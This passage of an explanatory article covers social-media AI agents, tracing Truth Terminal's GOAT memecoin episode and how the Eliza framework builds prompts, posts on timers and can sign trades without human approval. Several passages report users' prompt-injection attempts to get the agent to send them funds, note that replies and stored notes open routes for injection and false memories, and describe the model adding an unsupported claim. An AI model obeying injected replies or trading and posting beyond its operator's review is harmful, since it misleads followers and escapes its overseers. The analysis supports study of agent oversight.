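# The Eliza agent trend: AI agents that post on social media, and what they mean for oversight

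## How does an AI agent with its own account differ from a chatbot?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as publishing a post or making a payment. In 2024 and 2025 developers began to give agents their own social media accounts, along with cryptocurrency wallets and tradable tokens. The best known was Truth Terminal, which posted on X (formerly Twitter). Many others ran on Eliza, an open-source framework that its developers renamed ElizaOS in January 2025. A chatbot may use the same language model as one of these agents, but a person reads what the chatbot writes before it has any effect, while an agent can publish a post or make a purchase without anyone checking it first.

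Software that posts by itself is older than today's language models. Rule-based social bots, which post on a timer or repost anything containing a keyword, were common on Twitter long before 2016. That year, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because users had steered it into racist posts. The Eliza framework is named after a much earlier program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions.

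### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Engineers often treat it as "a stateless service" (*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, 2026), meaning it keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chat model is a language model that answers a person's message. It appears to remember the conversation because the program around it resends the earlier messages with each new one.

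An agent needs a more active program around the model than a chatbot does, which engineers call a harness. It also needs an operator, the person or organisation that sets up the agent, holds its passwords and can switch it off. If the agent runs an account on X, the harness first fetches new replies and perhaps some token prices, and joins them into one long text with the operator's instructions and notes from earlier rounds. The model then chooses what to do by returning text in a format that the harness can parse, such as the name of an action ("post") followed by the wording. The harness sends the wording to X, stores the result in a database for the next round, and starts again.

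None of this takes much code. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes the same cycle of parsing, executing and feeding back results, counts a script of a few dozen lines as an agent if it connects to a model, runs that cycle and has tools to act with. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), an agent's identity depends above all on its prompt, and the operator can in principle replace the model. The account would keep its name and followers after such a change.

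Researchers disagree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither mentions whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of agents, requires that an agent be able to act without human approval of each step. It also distinguishes agents from chatbots on the ground that chatbots have no tools, which is out of date because many chat products now search the web and run code. A better dividing line is whether the system can cause side effects, which are changes to something outside the program. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims* sorts tools this way, and by that test a post or a payment has a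 side effect but a web search does not.

### What an account, an API key and a wallet add

An AI agent with its own account posts to people who never asked for its output. Anyone on the platform can also reply, and the harness may pass the reply to the model.

An API (application programming interface) lets programs use a company's service, much as a website lets people use it. An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. A posting agent typically needs one key to call the model, which the operator pays to use, and another to publish on the platform. The platform can tell from the publishing key which account is posting, but not whether a person or a language model wrote the text. If something goes wrong, the operator or the company that issued the key can cancel it.

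With a crypto wallet, there is no such company to call. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a wallet stores private keys rather than the crypto assets themselves. Private keys are passcodes that authorise transactions on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Nobody can change or replace a private key once it exists, and any person or program that can use it can spend the money. An agent that makes payments by itself needs a key that an internet-connected program can reach. The SEC calls this a "hot wallet" and rates it as generally less secure than keeping the key offline.

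Having its own account widens what an agent can do, but doesn't determine how closely anyone supervises it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools. Autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to run without the user's involvement. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with an account and a funded wallet could have a lot of agency and little autonomy, if it had to ask before every post and payment. The paper argues that an agent's autonomy is the developer's choice and does not follow from how capable the model is.

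### Tokens, memecoins, market capitalisation and DAOs

A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. (The word fragments that language models process are also called tokens, but they are unrelated.) Whoever creates a token decides how many units there will be and what, if anything, they do. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a joint document of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), makes this point about crypto assets in general. A token that carries an agent's name therefore need not give its holders any share in the agent or any say over it.

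A memecoin is a token whose price depends on attention, not earnings. The two regulators describe it as a crypto asset inspired by internet memes, characters, current events or trends, whose creator tries to gather an enthusiastic online crowd to buy and trade it. The SEC's earlier *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* described the price as "driven primarily by market demand and speculation". An account that posts around the clock and draws a following supplies the attention that supports such a price. Some of the apparent demand is fake. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, collected data on 34,988 memecoins and found 707 that more than doubled in price over three months. Of those, 82.6% showed signs of artificial growth, such as wash trading, in which traders sell a token back and forth among themselves to simulate interest.

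Market capitalisation is a token's latest price times its supply. In *No, Trump didn't make $50 billion from his memecoin*, the newsletter writer Molly White explains that if someone creates a billion tokens and sells one for a dollar, the token has a market capitalisation of $1 billion. She also cites hackers who stole tokens nominally worth $166 million but could turn only about 2% of that into cash, because their own selling made the price collapse.

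Simple arithmetic explains such a collapse. Many new tokens trade against an automated pool that holds *x* units of an established currency and *y* tokens and sets prices so that *x* times *y* stays constant. The quoted price is *x*/*y*. As *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (2026) derives, someone who sells *q* tokens into the pool receives *xq*/(*y* + *q*), ignoring fees, so valuing the holding at the quoted price overstates the proceeds by a factor of 1 + *q*/*y*. For example, if the pool holds 100 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain) and a million tokens, a trader with nine million more has a holding worth 900 SOL at the quoted price but would receive only 90 SOL for selling all of it.

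A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a fund or group governed by token holders' votes. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, holds its rules and treasury. In the simplest design, the contract makes a payment automatically once a vote passes. Many DAOs are less automatic, and the Ethereum website's guide *What is a DAO?* notes that the money can instead be held in a wallet shared by 5 to 20 trusted members, who carry out what the others have voted for. ai16z, the crypto investment project that produced the Eliza framework, called itself a DAO.

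### Four questions, and one sentence in two systems

The table compares a chat model with an agent that has an account and a wallet and runs without anyone's approval.

| | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange? | The person who types a message | A timer, or a stranger who replies to the account |
| Who reads the output first? | The same person | The harness, and after it the public |
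| Can anyone undo the act? | Nothing has happened until the person acts | A post, only in part; a crypto payment, hardly ever |
| Who holds the keys? | The person, who keeps their own passwords | The operator, who has put them where the program can use them |

Who starts the work matters because a person who has asked for something is waiting for it and will notice if the result is wrong. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services. For an agent that posts on a timer, that request may be a configuration file the operator wrote months ago.

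An agent's posts and payments are hard to undo for different reasons. An operator can delete a post, but can't remove screenshots of it or reverse the trades that followers made because of it. With a cryptocurrency payment, the operator has no bank to ask for a refund. The entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* in the journal *Internet Policy Review* describes how an attacker stole $50 million in 2016 from TheDAO, a venture fund that ran as code on the Ethereum blockchain, and how restoring the money required a fork, or a split in the blockchain itself. An operator whose agent buys the wrong memecoin can't expect a fork to reverse the purchase.

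If someone asks a chatbot for an investment tip and it replies "buy this token", no money moves unless that person makes the purchase. They may dismiss the advice as foolish. Even if they don't, they still have to open a wallet, find the token, enter an amount and confirm, and they can stop at any of those steps.

An agent's harness can treat the same three words as a post or as an order. If it treats them as a post, they go out under the agent's name, and the first people to read them are followers who may well own the token or be about to buy it. If it treats them as an order, it fills in the token's address and an amount, signs the transaction with the private key and sends it to the blockchain. Buying and selling is a standard use of such software. In *Eliza*, Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) put buy and sell orders first in their list of example actions, and they urge developers to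 build in validation because money is at stake. Such validation can catch a malformed address or an amount above a limit, but it doesn't establish whether the purchase is a good idea, and there is no longer a person between the model's output and the signature to ask.

### Three degrees of oversight

An operator can restore human review before an agent acts. Under this prior review, the harness holds each post or payment in a queue until a person reads and approves it. Under later monitoring, the action takes effect first, and a person or program checks it afterwards using logs or the public account. With no review, the operator hears of a mistake from someone else, if at all.

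An operator can supervise different actions by the same agent to different degrees. They might approve each payment, let posts go out without approval, and check the account every evening. Prior review doesn't guarantee much by itself. Feng and colleagues, who call the person in this position an approver, worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" once that person loses interest, which could easily happen to a reviewer with two hundred queued posts. At their highest level of autonomy, the person is only an observer, with activity logs and an emergency off-switch that can prevent further posts but can't undo those already published.

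People use the word "autonomous" for agents with very different degrees of independence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, low when the agent pauses often for approval and high when it decides and executes on its own. *ASTELD* cites a five-level scale on which an agent at the lowest level still needs an instruction for every action. The word is also unsettled for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). The *Internet Policy Review* entry finds it unclear whether a DAO must run without any human intervention or merely not depend on the whims of a few people. This loose usage makes it harder to judge an agent from outside. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent they were operating themselves. A follower on X has even less information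 than those users. Gao and colleagues describe Eliza as a framework for "autonomous AI agents", but their table of features also lists support for a human in the loop, so an agent built on it may post with or without a person's approval.

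## What did Truth Terminal do, and who approved its posts?

Truth Terminal was much less independent than many people trading on its words believed. Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* describes its operator, Andy Ayrey, as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Ayrey chose among the model's outputs, decided whom it answered on X, and controlled its money.

### Infinite Backrooms and the model that came out of it

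Ayrey launched a website called Infinite Backrooms on 19 March 2024, according to *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline of the affair in Blockworks' crypto newsletter. The site stored conversations between two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus, with no person typing in between. According to a 2025 profile of Ayrey in the online magazine Pirate Wires, he prompted one copy with ideas about self-awareness and consciousness. He gave the other a prompt, then popular among AI hobbyists, that made it imitate a computer instead of a helpful assistant. The two copies then replied to each other without end.

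By Ayrey's count, about a third of roughly 9,000 conversations drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one of them, the two copies made up a religion around "goatse", an obscene photograph that people shared on the early web to shock each other. Ayrey wrote a mock-academic paper about it in April and listed Claude as co-author.

He then made his own model by fine-tuning Llama 70B, which Meta publishes in a form that anyone can modify. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller body of text, in this case about 500 megabytes that included his own chats with Claude. According to Blockworks, the text also included the Backrooms conversations and the paper. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude, but that he botched the code. The training data filled up with moments when he had said something that made Claude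 refuse a request, and the finished model wrote like an attention-seeking teenager on a forum from the early 2000s. The fixation on goatse that made the account famous came from text about it in the training data.

The account @truth_terminal began posting on X in June 2024. Blockworks dates the launch to 17 June, and Know Your Meme, a reference site on internet culture, records Ayrey replying in one of the account's threads that day. Pirate Wires dates the first posts to July.

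### Andreessen's bitcoin and the GOAT token

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among the early followers. On 8 July he wrote "FREE @truth_terminal", and the account replied over several posts with what it could use money for. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* lists a processor of its own, "AI tunings", "financial security" and a "token of appreciation" for "my creator". Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. He later called the payment an unconditional research grant to the account and to Ayrey.

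Three months later, on 10 October, an anonymous person issued a memecoin named Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. The name came from the account's posts. "Someone else did and tagged ToT which then endorsed it," Ayrey wrote on X, using the initials of Terminal of Truths, the model's other name. According to the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, an X user asked for a Solana address so that people could send the agent some GOAT, the account posted one, and the price rose sharply. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, adds that people who already held GOAT coaxed the agent into talking about it to draw attention to their investment.

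The larger jump in GOAT's price came on 15 October, when an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had paid an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had "spawned" a token worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean that the AI had created the coin. DL News reports that GOAT doubled in value by the end of the day and that its market capitalisation reached $300 million on 17 October.

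On 20 October Truth Terminal wrote "grouops" for "groups". Dozens of X users decided that a person must be writing the posts, and traders sold the token. It lost nearly 60% of its value, or more than $150 million of market capitalisation, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey answered that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X in a session, because it starts to imitate what it reads.

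He also disclosed then that he held 1.25 million GOAT himself and had never traded any. The agent's wallet held about 1.93 million. The table shows the value of both holdings at that week's prices.

| Date in 2024 | GOAT price | Agent's holding | Ayrey's holding | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, first peak | $0.52 | $1.00 million | $0.65 million | Lazar |
| 21 October, low | $0.21 | $0.41 million | $0.26 million | The Defiant |
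| Soon after the low | $0.39 | $0.75 million | $0.49 million | The Defiant |
| Second peak, by 25 October | $0.85 | $1.64 million | $1.06 million | Lazar |
| 25 October | $0.70 | $1.35 million | $0.88 million | Lazar |

Truth Terminal, the "first AI millionaire" in headlines, was therefore a millionaire on 20 October, but not on 21 October, and was one again by the 25th. Blockworks describes all of these tokens as gifts, so neither holding came from skilful trading. GOAT's market capitalisation had passed $1 billion by 17 November. Pirate Wires puts the peak at $1.3 billion but gives no date. CoinGape, a crypto news site, reported an early 2025 swap of 3.07 million GOAT for $1.2 million of another token, which implies a price of about 39 cents per GOAT.

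### What Ayrey did between the model and the public

Some of the people closest to the story called the account autonomous. Squiffs described an X profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the notes to an episode of their podcast, describes an "autonomous chatbot" that produced its posts independently.

Ayrey gave a different description in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an undated interview with Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Asked about agents, he said he wasn't sure whether the agent in this case was the model, the ideas or the bot. He said of the bot that he selects branches, finds the salient parts and creates completions, and so manages to "navigate my way down into branches of novelty".

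A completion is the model's continuation of a text. The program usually picks each word partly at random, so the same starting text gives a different completion every time. An operator can generate several completions, keep the one he likes, and have the model continue from there. These alternatives are called branches. The chosen branch becomes part of the text the model continues, so each choice influences everything after it.

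Ayrey also said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not inject messages into its prompts. Both statements could be true even if he steered the account heavily by choosing which completions to post. Suppose that one completion in fifty recommends some token, and that the operator reads fifty before posting one. The chance that at least one of them recommends the token is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. He could then publish a recommendation that the model rarely produces, without writing any of it himself. How many completions Ayrey read per post is not public, but he could only choose from what the model wrote.

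Lazar reports that the model saw a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and direct messages, and that Ayrey also decided which ones it would answer.

Whether Ayrey read every post before it went out is harder to establish. Blockworks states without qualification that he approved the tweets. On 20 October an X user proposed a correction to a viral post, writing that the bot's human creator curated and posted its text; Birdwatch Archive (2024) keeps a copy. DL News reports that Ayrey monitored the account in case he had to stop it from saying something racist, and that he had deleted only two posts, both with the original goatse picture. Since those posts were already public when he deleted them, either he failed to catch them in review or some posts went out before he had read them. But in 2025 he mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth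 Terminal tweet", so he must have seen some texts before publication. On balance, he seems to have reviewed posts in advance but been permissive about what he let through.

According to Lazar, Ayrey filtered out racism and let sexual content through. Nothing suggests that he checked the posts as financial promotion, though by late October promotion was their most expensive effect. Pirate Wires mentions a post about a token that the account published because a user had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. If Ayrey read that post before it was published, he allowed it.

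### Who controlled the wallet

Ayrey confirmed in July 2024 that he had created the bitcoin wallet, and in October that he controlled the agent's crypto wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. The Breakdown's *Thursday partially sentient mailbag*, a newsletter published on 24 October, found no sign that the agent could buy or sell tokens and assumed that Ayrey traded them on its behalf.

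Many X users tried prompt injection, writing posts meant to make the model send them its funds. Lazar called this pointless, because the agent "can only act through Ayrey". If the model wrote "I am sending you my GOAT", no GOAT would be transferred. Truth Terminal's posts led other people to move money, but they couldn't move its own funds, unlike an agent whose program can sign transactions with a private key.

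### Did an AI talk people into giving it resources?

Alarmed observers took the money as evidence of persuasion. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 November 2024, treats the case as a demonstration that AI can manipulate markets and calls it a "warning shot", an early failure that hints at worse ones. According to The Breakdown, by then one man ran an X account for the bot, a rich man (Andreessen) had sent it bitcoin, and a powerful one (Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase) had offered to help make it truly autonomous.

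Ayrey partly agrees. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He has also argued on X that an AI can use people and markets as tools without being conscious or wanting to escape. His reasoning is that ideas that spread get copied, other ideas die out, and the surviving ideas will tend to get whatever they need from people.

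Persuasion by the model explains less of the gifts, however, when each is considered separately. In a podcast that October, Andreessen acknowledged that sending money to Truth Terminal "is equivalent to sending the money to Andy". He knew he was funding a person whose project amused him. The posts that asked for the money, including the line about a reward for the creator, had appeared on an account that the creator controlled.

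The people who sent tokens in October had another motive, which was to get a popular account to mention coins they owned. By Squiffs's account, they did more to influence the agent than it did to influence them. Pirate Wires describes scammers and fans issuing thousands of further memecoins and donating them to the wallet in the hope that the publicity would raise the price. This worked for Fartcoin, which reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

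The remaining evidence is Ayrey's own statement that the model changed what he did. He may well be right, but he was describing his own project, which was partly an art project, and he had a six-figure stake in its token. The completions he discarded would be better evidence. The more often they contained requests for money, the stronger the case for attributing the request to the model rather than to Ayrey's selection. Byron Gilliam of The Breakdown was unimpressed either way, and pointed out that dogs get people to feed them by looking cute.

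### Was it only a story about crypto?

Sceptics replied within days that the episode had little to do with AI. An unrelated person had made the coin, traders had given the agent its tokens for free, and the hundreds of millions in the headlines were a market capitalisation that nobody could have cashed out. Protos called the popular version a "sensational fake news story". It argued that Ayrey bore any legal duties from promoting the token, because he could change the agent's code or shut it down whenever he liked. The Daily Dot traced the money in the agent's wallet, then nearly half a million dollars, to donations from memecoin traders.

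The sceptics had the facts right, but the point about market capitalisation applies less to the agent's wallet than to GOAT as a whole. The agent held about 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of a supply of roughly a billion. If the pool had contained 20 million GOAT, then by the formula for automated pools, the quoted price would have overstated the proceeds from selling the agent's entire holding by just under 10%. Lazar also thought the agent could probably have sold its tokens for a good part of their quoted value.

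The AI also seems to have mattered. GOAT, which had an AI in its origin story, was the one among Solana's millions of memecoins that reached Binance, a large crypto exchange, within two weeks. Blockworks thought this story was what let buyers justify choosing GOAT over the rest. The typing error on 20 October came close to a test of that, because nothing about the token changed except that traders began to suspect a human author, and its price fell by more than half. Some sellers may just have been taking profits after a peak. DL News had reported three days earlier that Ayrey controlled the account and watched over its posts. So the price depended in part on who traders believed was writing the posts, and many of them were wrong.

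### Lazar's agent economy

Lazar, who had followed the account since its launch, accepted nearly everything the sceptics said about autonomy. He described Ayrey as the agent's own agent, who consulted it and then acted for it. He still thought the case was an early sign of an economy in which AI agents take part. He argued that people built institutions such as markets to suit human strengths and weaknesses, and that AI agents will have different ones. Economists had expected software traders to be coldly rational, but Truth Terminal behaved like a foul-mouthed teenager. He also argued that nobody can forecast the result by studying one agent at a time. He traced GOAT's rise partly to an exchange between Truth Terminal and another AI account, Fi, and partly to swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and advertise coins named after them. He expected such interactions to cause new kinds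 of "flash crash", the sudden collapses that followed the arrival of high-speed trading programs in stock markets.

His account describes October 2024 less well than the sceptics' does, because he has little evidence that bots played a part. He says that trading bots were "no doubt" involved, but he is guessing. The acts that can be tied to a name or a date were mostly human: somebody issued the coin, somebody tagged the agent, and on 15 October a great many people misread a post.

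As a forecast, it requires only that later developers give an agent both an account and usable keys, with nobody in Ayrey's role. Eliza already let them do this. Lazar opposed a ban, partly because he thought agents would be hard to detect. He preferred open research, and saw small shocks like this one as a kind of inoculation for society. In this one, anyone who bought GOAT at 52 cents and sold at 21 lost about 60% of their money.

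### The hijacking of Ayrey's account, and the project since

In late October 2024, thieves took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to advertise a token named after Infinite Backrooms. Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, attributes the takeover to a SIM swap at Ayrey's mobile carrier. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, and can then receive login codes sent by text message. The token reached a market capitalisation of $25 million and then lost 98% of its value. The thieves made about $600,000.

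Followers trusted Ayrey's word on anything to do with Truth Terminal, and anyone who took control of his phone number could speak as him, so the thieves did not need to fool a language model. On 27 November ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces payments on blockchains, accused a former professional Fortnite player of running a series of such frauds worth about $3.5 million. Qureshi reports in *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug-Pulls* that the accusation also covered the hijacked accounts of McDonald's and the singer Usher. Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that his hacker was in Australia and had lost the money in online casinos.

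Users kept pressing Truth Terminal to endorse coins, and Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its dealings with crypto accounts. In January 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the project's wallets and intellectual property. CoinGape reports that he also assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to represent the agent, and that he considered these arrangements a short-term solution. According to Pirate Wires, the foundation lets the agent enter into contracts, though human custodians still have to help.

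By the time of the Pirate Wires profile, the account had about a quarter of a million followers. Ayrey had started a research lab, Upward Spiral, which aims to improve AI models by training them on stories and conversations that show cooperative behaviour. In the lab's forum Truth Terminal, one of its research subjects, talked with people who study AI consciousness and child development, and it repeatedly offered Ayrey all of its memecoin money. He hoped it would one day sit on his board. The Grid's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in a directory of crypto projects, lists the agent as live and calls it "semi-autonomous". The entry is undated, so it doesn't show whether the account was still posting in 2026.

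## How does an Eliza agent decide what to post?

An Eliza agent posts when a timer runs out. Its software combines recent posts, stored notes and a description of the agent's personality, sends them to a language model and posts the response. For Truth Terminal, Andy Ayrey himself chose which messages the model answered and which of its completions to post, whereas Eliza's standard posting code requests a single completion and posts it.

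### The parts of the framework

Gao and colleagues wrote Eliza in TypeScript, a programming language that many crypto developers already used for websites. Following one of their design principles, "Roughness is better", they preferred a simple design with some gaps to a complete one that would be hard to maintain. A central program, the runtime, connects a set of replaceable parts.

| Part | What it does | What it passes on |
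|---|---|---|
| Client | Connects the agent to a platform such as X or Discord | Incoming messages, to the runtime |
| Character file | Describes the agent's personality, knowledge and style | Text for the prompt |
| Providers | Look up current information, such as the time or a wallet's balance | Text for the prompt |
| Runtime | Assembles the prompt and calls the model | The model's answer, to a client or an action |
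| Actions | Do things other than write text, such as trade a token | A result, to the runtime |
| Evaluators | Extract facts from an exchange and track goals | Notes, to the memory store |
| Memory store | Keeps messages and notes in a database | Relevant entries, to the next prompt |
| Plugins | Bundle actions, providers and evaluators for one purpose | Extra parts, to the runtime |

The character file is a set of labelled fields in a text format called JSON, so an operator can give an agent a new personality without changing any code. The framework comes with three providers. One supplies the time, another supplies facts from the conversation, and the third uses recent messages to calculate how bored the agent should be, which helps regulate how much it joins in.

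To find relevant memories, the software turns each stored text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software retrieves the entries closest to the current conversation. A remark from months ago can return to the prompt when its subject comes up again. *elizaos v2*, an article by the software development company MetaLamp, describes this cycle as letting agents constantly learn and evolve, though the learning takes place only in the database and the language model is not retrained.

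### An invented agent, from timer to memory

Suppose that an operator wants an agent that posts as a retired lighthouse keeper. A short character file might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Lampwick",
  "system": "You are a retired lighthouse keeper who posts about the sea.",
  "bio": ["Has a dry sense of humour.", "Never gives sailing advice."],
  "topics": ["fog", "seabirds", "old lighthouses"],
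  "postExamples": ["The kettle and the foghorn are in the same key."],
  "clients": ["twitter"],
  "settings": {
    "TWITTER_POST_ENABLE": "true",
    "TWITTER_POST_INTERVAL_MIN": "90",
    "TWITTER_POST_INTERVAL_MAX": "180"
  }
}
```

The operator first influences the posts by writing this file, but the runtime doesn't enforce its rules. It copies a rule such as "Never gives sailing advice" into the prompt, and no code checks whether the model's answer follows it. The setup tutorial from elizaOS, the project behind the framework, suggests a similar line for avoiding controversial topics.

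Passwords and keys go into a separate file. In February 2025, an agent could post either through X's login system for programs or with the account's own login details (elizaOS, 2025). An operator who chose the second method gave the program the same access to the account as a person has.

The posting code in elizaOS's *Developer Guide* picks a random delay between the two limits, varies it slightly and waits. If the delay ends at 7.10 on a Tuesday morning, the runtime then collects Lampwick's recent posts, some trending topics and the sample post from the character file, and the time provider adds the date and hour.

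All this goes into a template. The one in version 0.25.6-alpha.1 of the X plugin, which elizaOS published in early 2025, has headings for recent messages, topics, directions for posting and recent interactions. It ends with an instruction to write a tweet of under 180 characters that matches the character's style and relates to the recent conversation. This last requirement steers the agent towards whatever people have recently been saying to it.

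The model might write: "Thick fog. Even the gulls are walking." If the text is too long, the software splits it into several posts. The post then enters a queue. Its wording is now final and nobody outside has seen it, so this is the natural place for a person to approve or reject it. In the guide's code, though, the queue holds posts only to stay within X's rate limits, which cap how often a program may send requests. The software then sends the post, keeps a copy and resets the timer.

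Twenty minutes later a stranger called Mara replies to Lampwick, "My grandad kept the light at Skerry Point for thirty years." By default the agent answers people who mention it, so the runtime builds a second prompt from the thread. It labels Lampwick's posts as the model's earlier answers and everyone else's as messages from a user. Mara's words therefore appear where a chat model normally receives its user's requests, and attackers can exploit this weakness.

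The agent can also reply to posts in its feed that don't mention it. To rank them, the guide gives each a score out of 100:

score = 3*U* + 2*T* + 5*R*

*U* rates the author, *T* how recent the post is, and *R* its relevance, each from 0 to 10. *T* starts at 10 and loses half a point per hour. *U* starts at 5 and rises by 2 for a verified account and by 1 for more than 10,000 followers, with smaller bonuses for things like earlier contact. If the operator has listed the account as a target, *U* is 10. For example, an hour-old post with a relevance of 6 from a verified account with 50,000 followers scores 24 + 19 + 30 = 73. A post of the same age with a relevance of 8 from an unknown account scores 15 + 19 + 40 = 74. The first account's verification and followers are thus worth almost two points of relevance, and the operator can outweigh either advantage by listing an account as a target.

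After the exchange with Mara, an evaluator extracts a fact, such as "Mara's grandfather kept the light at Skerry Point", and saves it in the memory store. The operator could read and correct these notes, but Gao and colleagues describe no step for doing so. Attackers can use the same route to plant false memories.

When the timer runs out again at 9.25, the prompt includes the conversation with Mara. The model writes, "Thirty years at Skerry Point and he never lost a ship. They don't make keepers like that now." Mara said nothing about ships, but the model added a detail that suits the character. The software stores this post too, so the unsupported claim can influence later posts.

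Outsiders can find it hard to tell why an agent has posted something strange. In January 2025, DegenSpartan, an agent run by the Eliza project, posted some odd emoji messages. A team member explained that they were accidental and that nobody had hacked the agent (elizaOS, 2025).

### A reply that leads to a payment

Now suppose the operator has added the Solana plugin and a funded wallet, and someone replies, "Put some of the lamp-oil money into WICK" (an invented token). The runtime matches the request to an available action. In Gao and colleagues' example, the purchase action is called EXECUTE_SWAP and has alternative names such as TRADE_TOKENS, so different wordings can trigger the same code. The wallet provider supplies the balance, and another provider calculates how much to spend at low, medium or high conviction.

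The action then gets a trust score for the trade and stops if the score is below a minimum. Otherwise, the program can sign the transaction and make the purchase. The code in the paper shows the trust check but leaves out the signing, and it contains no request for a person's approval. An operator who wanted an approval step would have to add it between the trust check and the signing.

The trust score is a weak substitute for that approval. It depends on both the token and who recommended it, so someone could build up a good record and then use it to recommend a bad token. A good score also doesn't mean the operator wants to own WICK.

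An agent can trade without receiving a message. elizaOS's *Client Packages* describes an "Auto" client that runs once an hour, collects recommendations from sources with high trust scores, analyses the tokens and makes the trades. The sample code has no step for a person to review the analysis before the trade.

### Posting intervals, trial runs and approval

Eliza gained a way to hold posts for approval in version 0.1.8, which was out by 12 January 2025, the same month as the paper (elizaOS, 2025). The elizaOS release notes list an "approval mechanism for Twitter posts via Discord bot", written by an outside contributor. The notes don't give the default setting, but the mechanism needs a Discord bot that the operator has connected, so a fresh installation would presumably publish posts without approval.

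The settings below come from two later reference pages and a tutorial, none of which has a date or version number. The developer guide covers plugin-twitter, which was the name of the X software by May 2025 according to elizaOS (2025). elizaOS's *Twitter/X Connector* is newer. The tutorial's column shows the sample settings a beginner would copy, not the software's defaults.

| Setting | elizaOS developer guide | elizaOS connector page | elizaOS tutorial sample |
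|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic posting | Off | On | On |
| Time between posts | 90–180 minutes | 90–180 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| Trial run without publishing | Off | Off | Not listed |
| Automatic replies to mentions | On | On | On |
| Automatic likes and reposts | Off | On | Not listed |
| Human approval of posts | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The two reference pages give different defaults for automatic posting. In the developer guide, posting is off until an operator switches it on. The connector's page has it on by default, and the software loads the X connection once it finds an access key in the configuration. An operator who only wanted the agent to read X would have to turn posting off.

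The switch's name also differs between documents. It is TWITTER_POST_ENABLE in the developer guide, TWITTER_ENABLE_POST_GENERATION in the tutorial, and TWITTER_ENABLE_POST on an earlier plugin page from elizaOS. Someone who follows the wrong page could set a name that their version ignores and believe they have turned posting off.

An agent that posts every 90 to 180 minutes makes 8 to 16 scheduled posts a day, which a person could easily read in advance. At the tutorial's interval of one to two minutes, it makes 720 to 1,440, and reading each for ten seconds would take two to four hours a day, not counting replies. The tutorial's author may have chosen the short interval so that beginners would see a result quickly, but the page has no advice to lengthen it afterwards.

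The interval doesn't limit replies, reposts and quotations, which run on other timers. This confused operators. elizaOS's *coders 2025-01-05* (2025), a summary of the developers' chat, describes a user whose agent was posting very frequently despite the action interval they had set. When someone asked that month how to control the frequency, the project advised turning off action processing as well as adjusting the posting settings (elizaOS, 2025).

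In a trial run, or "dry run", the agent writes posts but doesn't publish them. elizaOS's *Test Environment Setup* recommends dry runs for all tests. An operator can use one to read a week's output before letting the agent go public. A dry run can't show how the agent will behave in conversation, because nobody replies to unpublished posts and so no replies enter its memory. This mode also has no button for publishing a draft the operator likes. Version 0.1.8 fixed the dry run on X, so the feature had evidently been faulty before then.

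elizaOS's *Basic Bot Setup* goes the other way. Its sample agent has posting enabled and publishes its first post immediately on starting up. An operator who copied this without changes would first read the agent's writing on X, along with everyone else.

### "Human-in-the-loop" and "full control"

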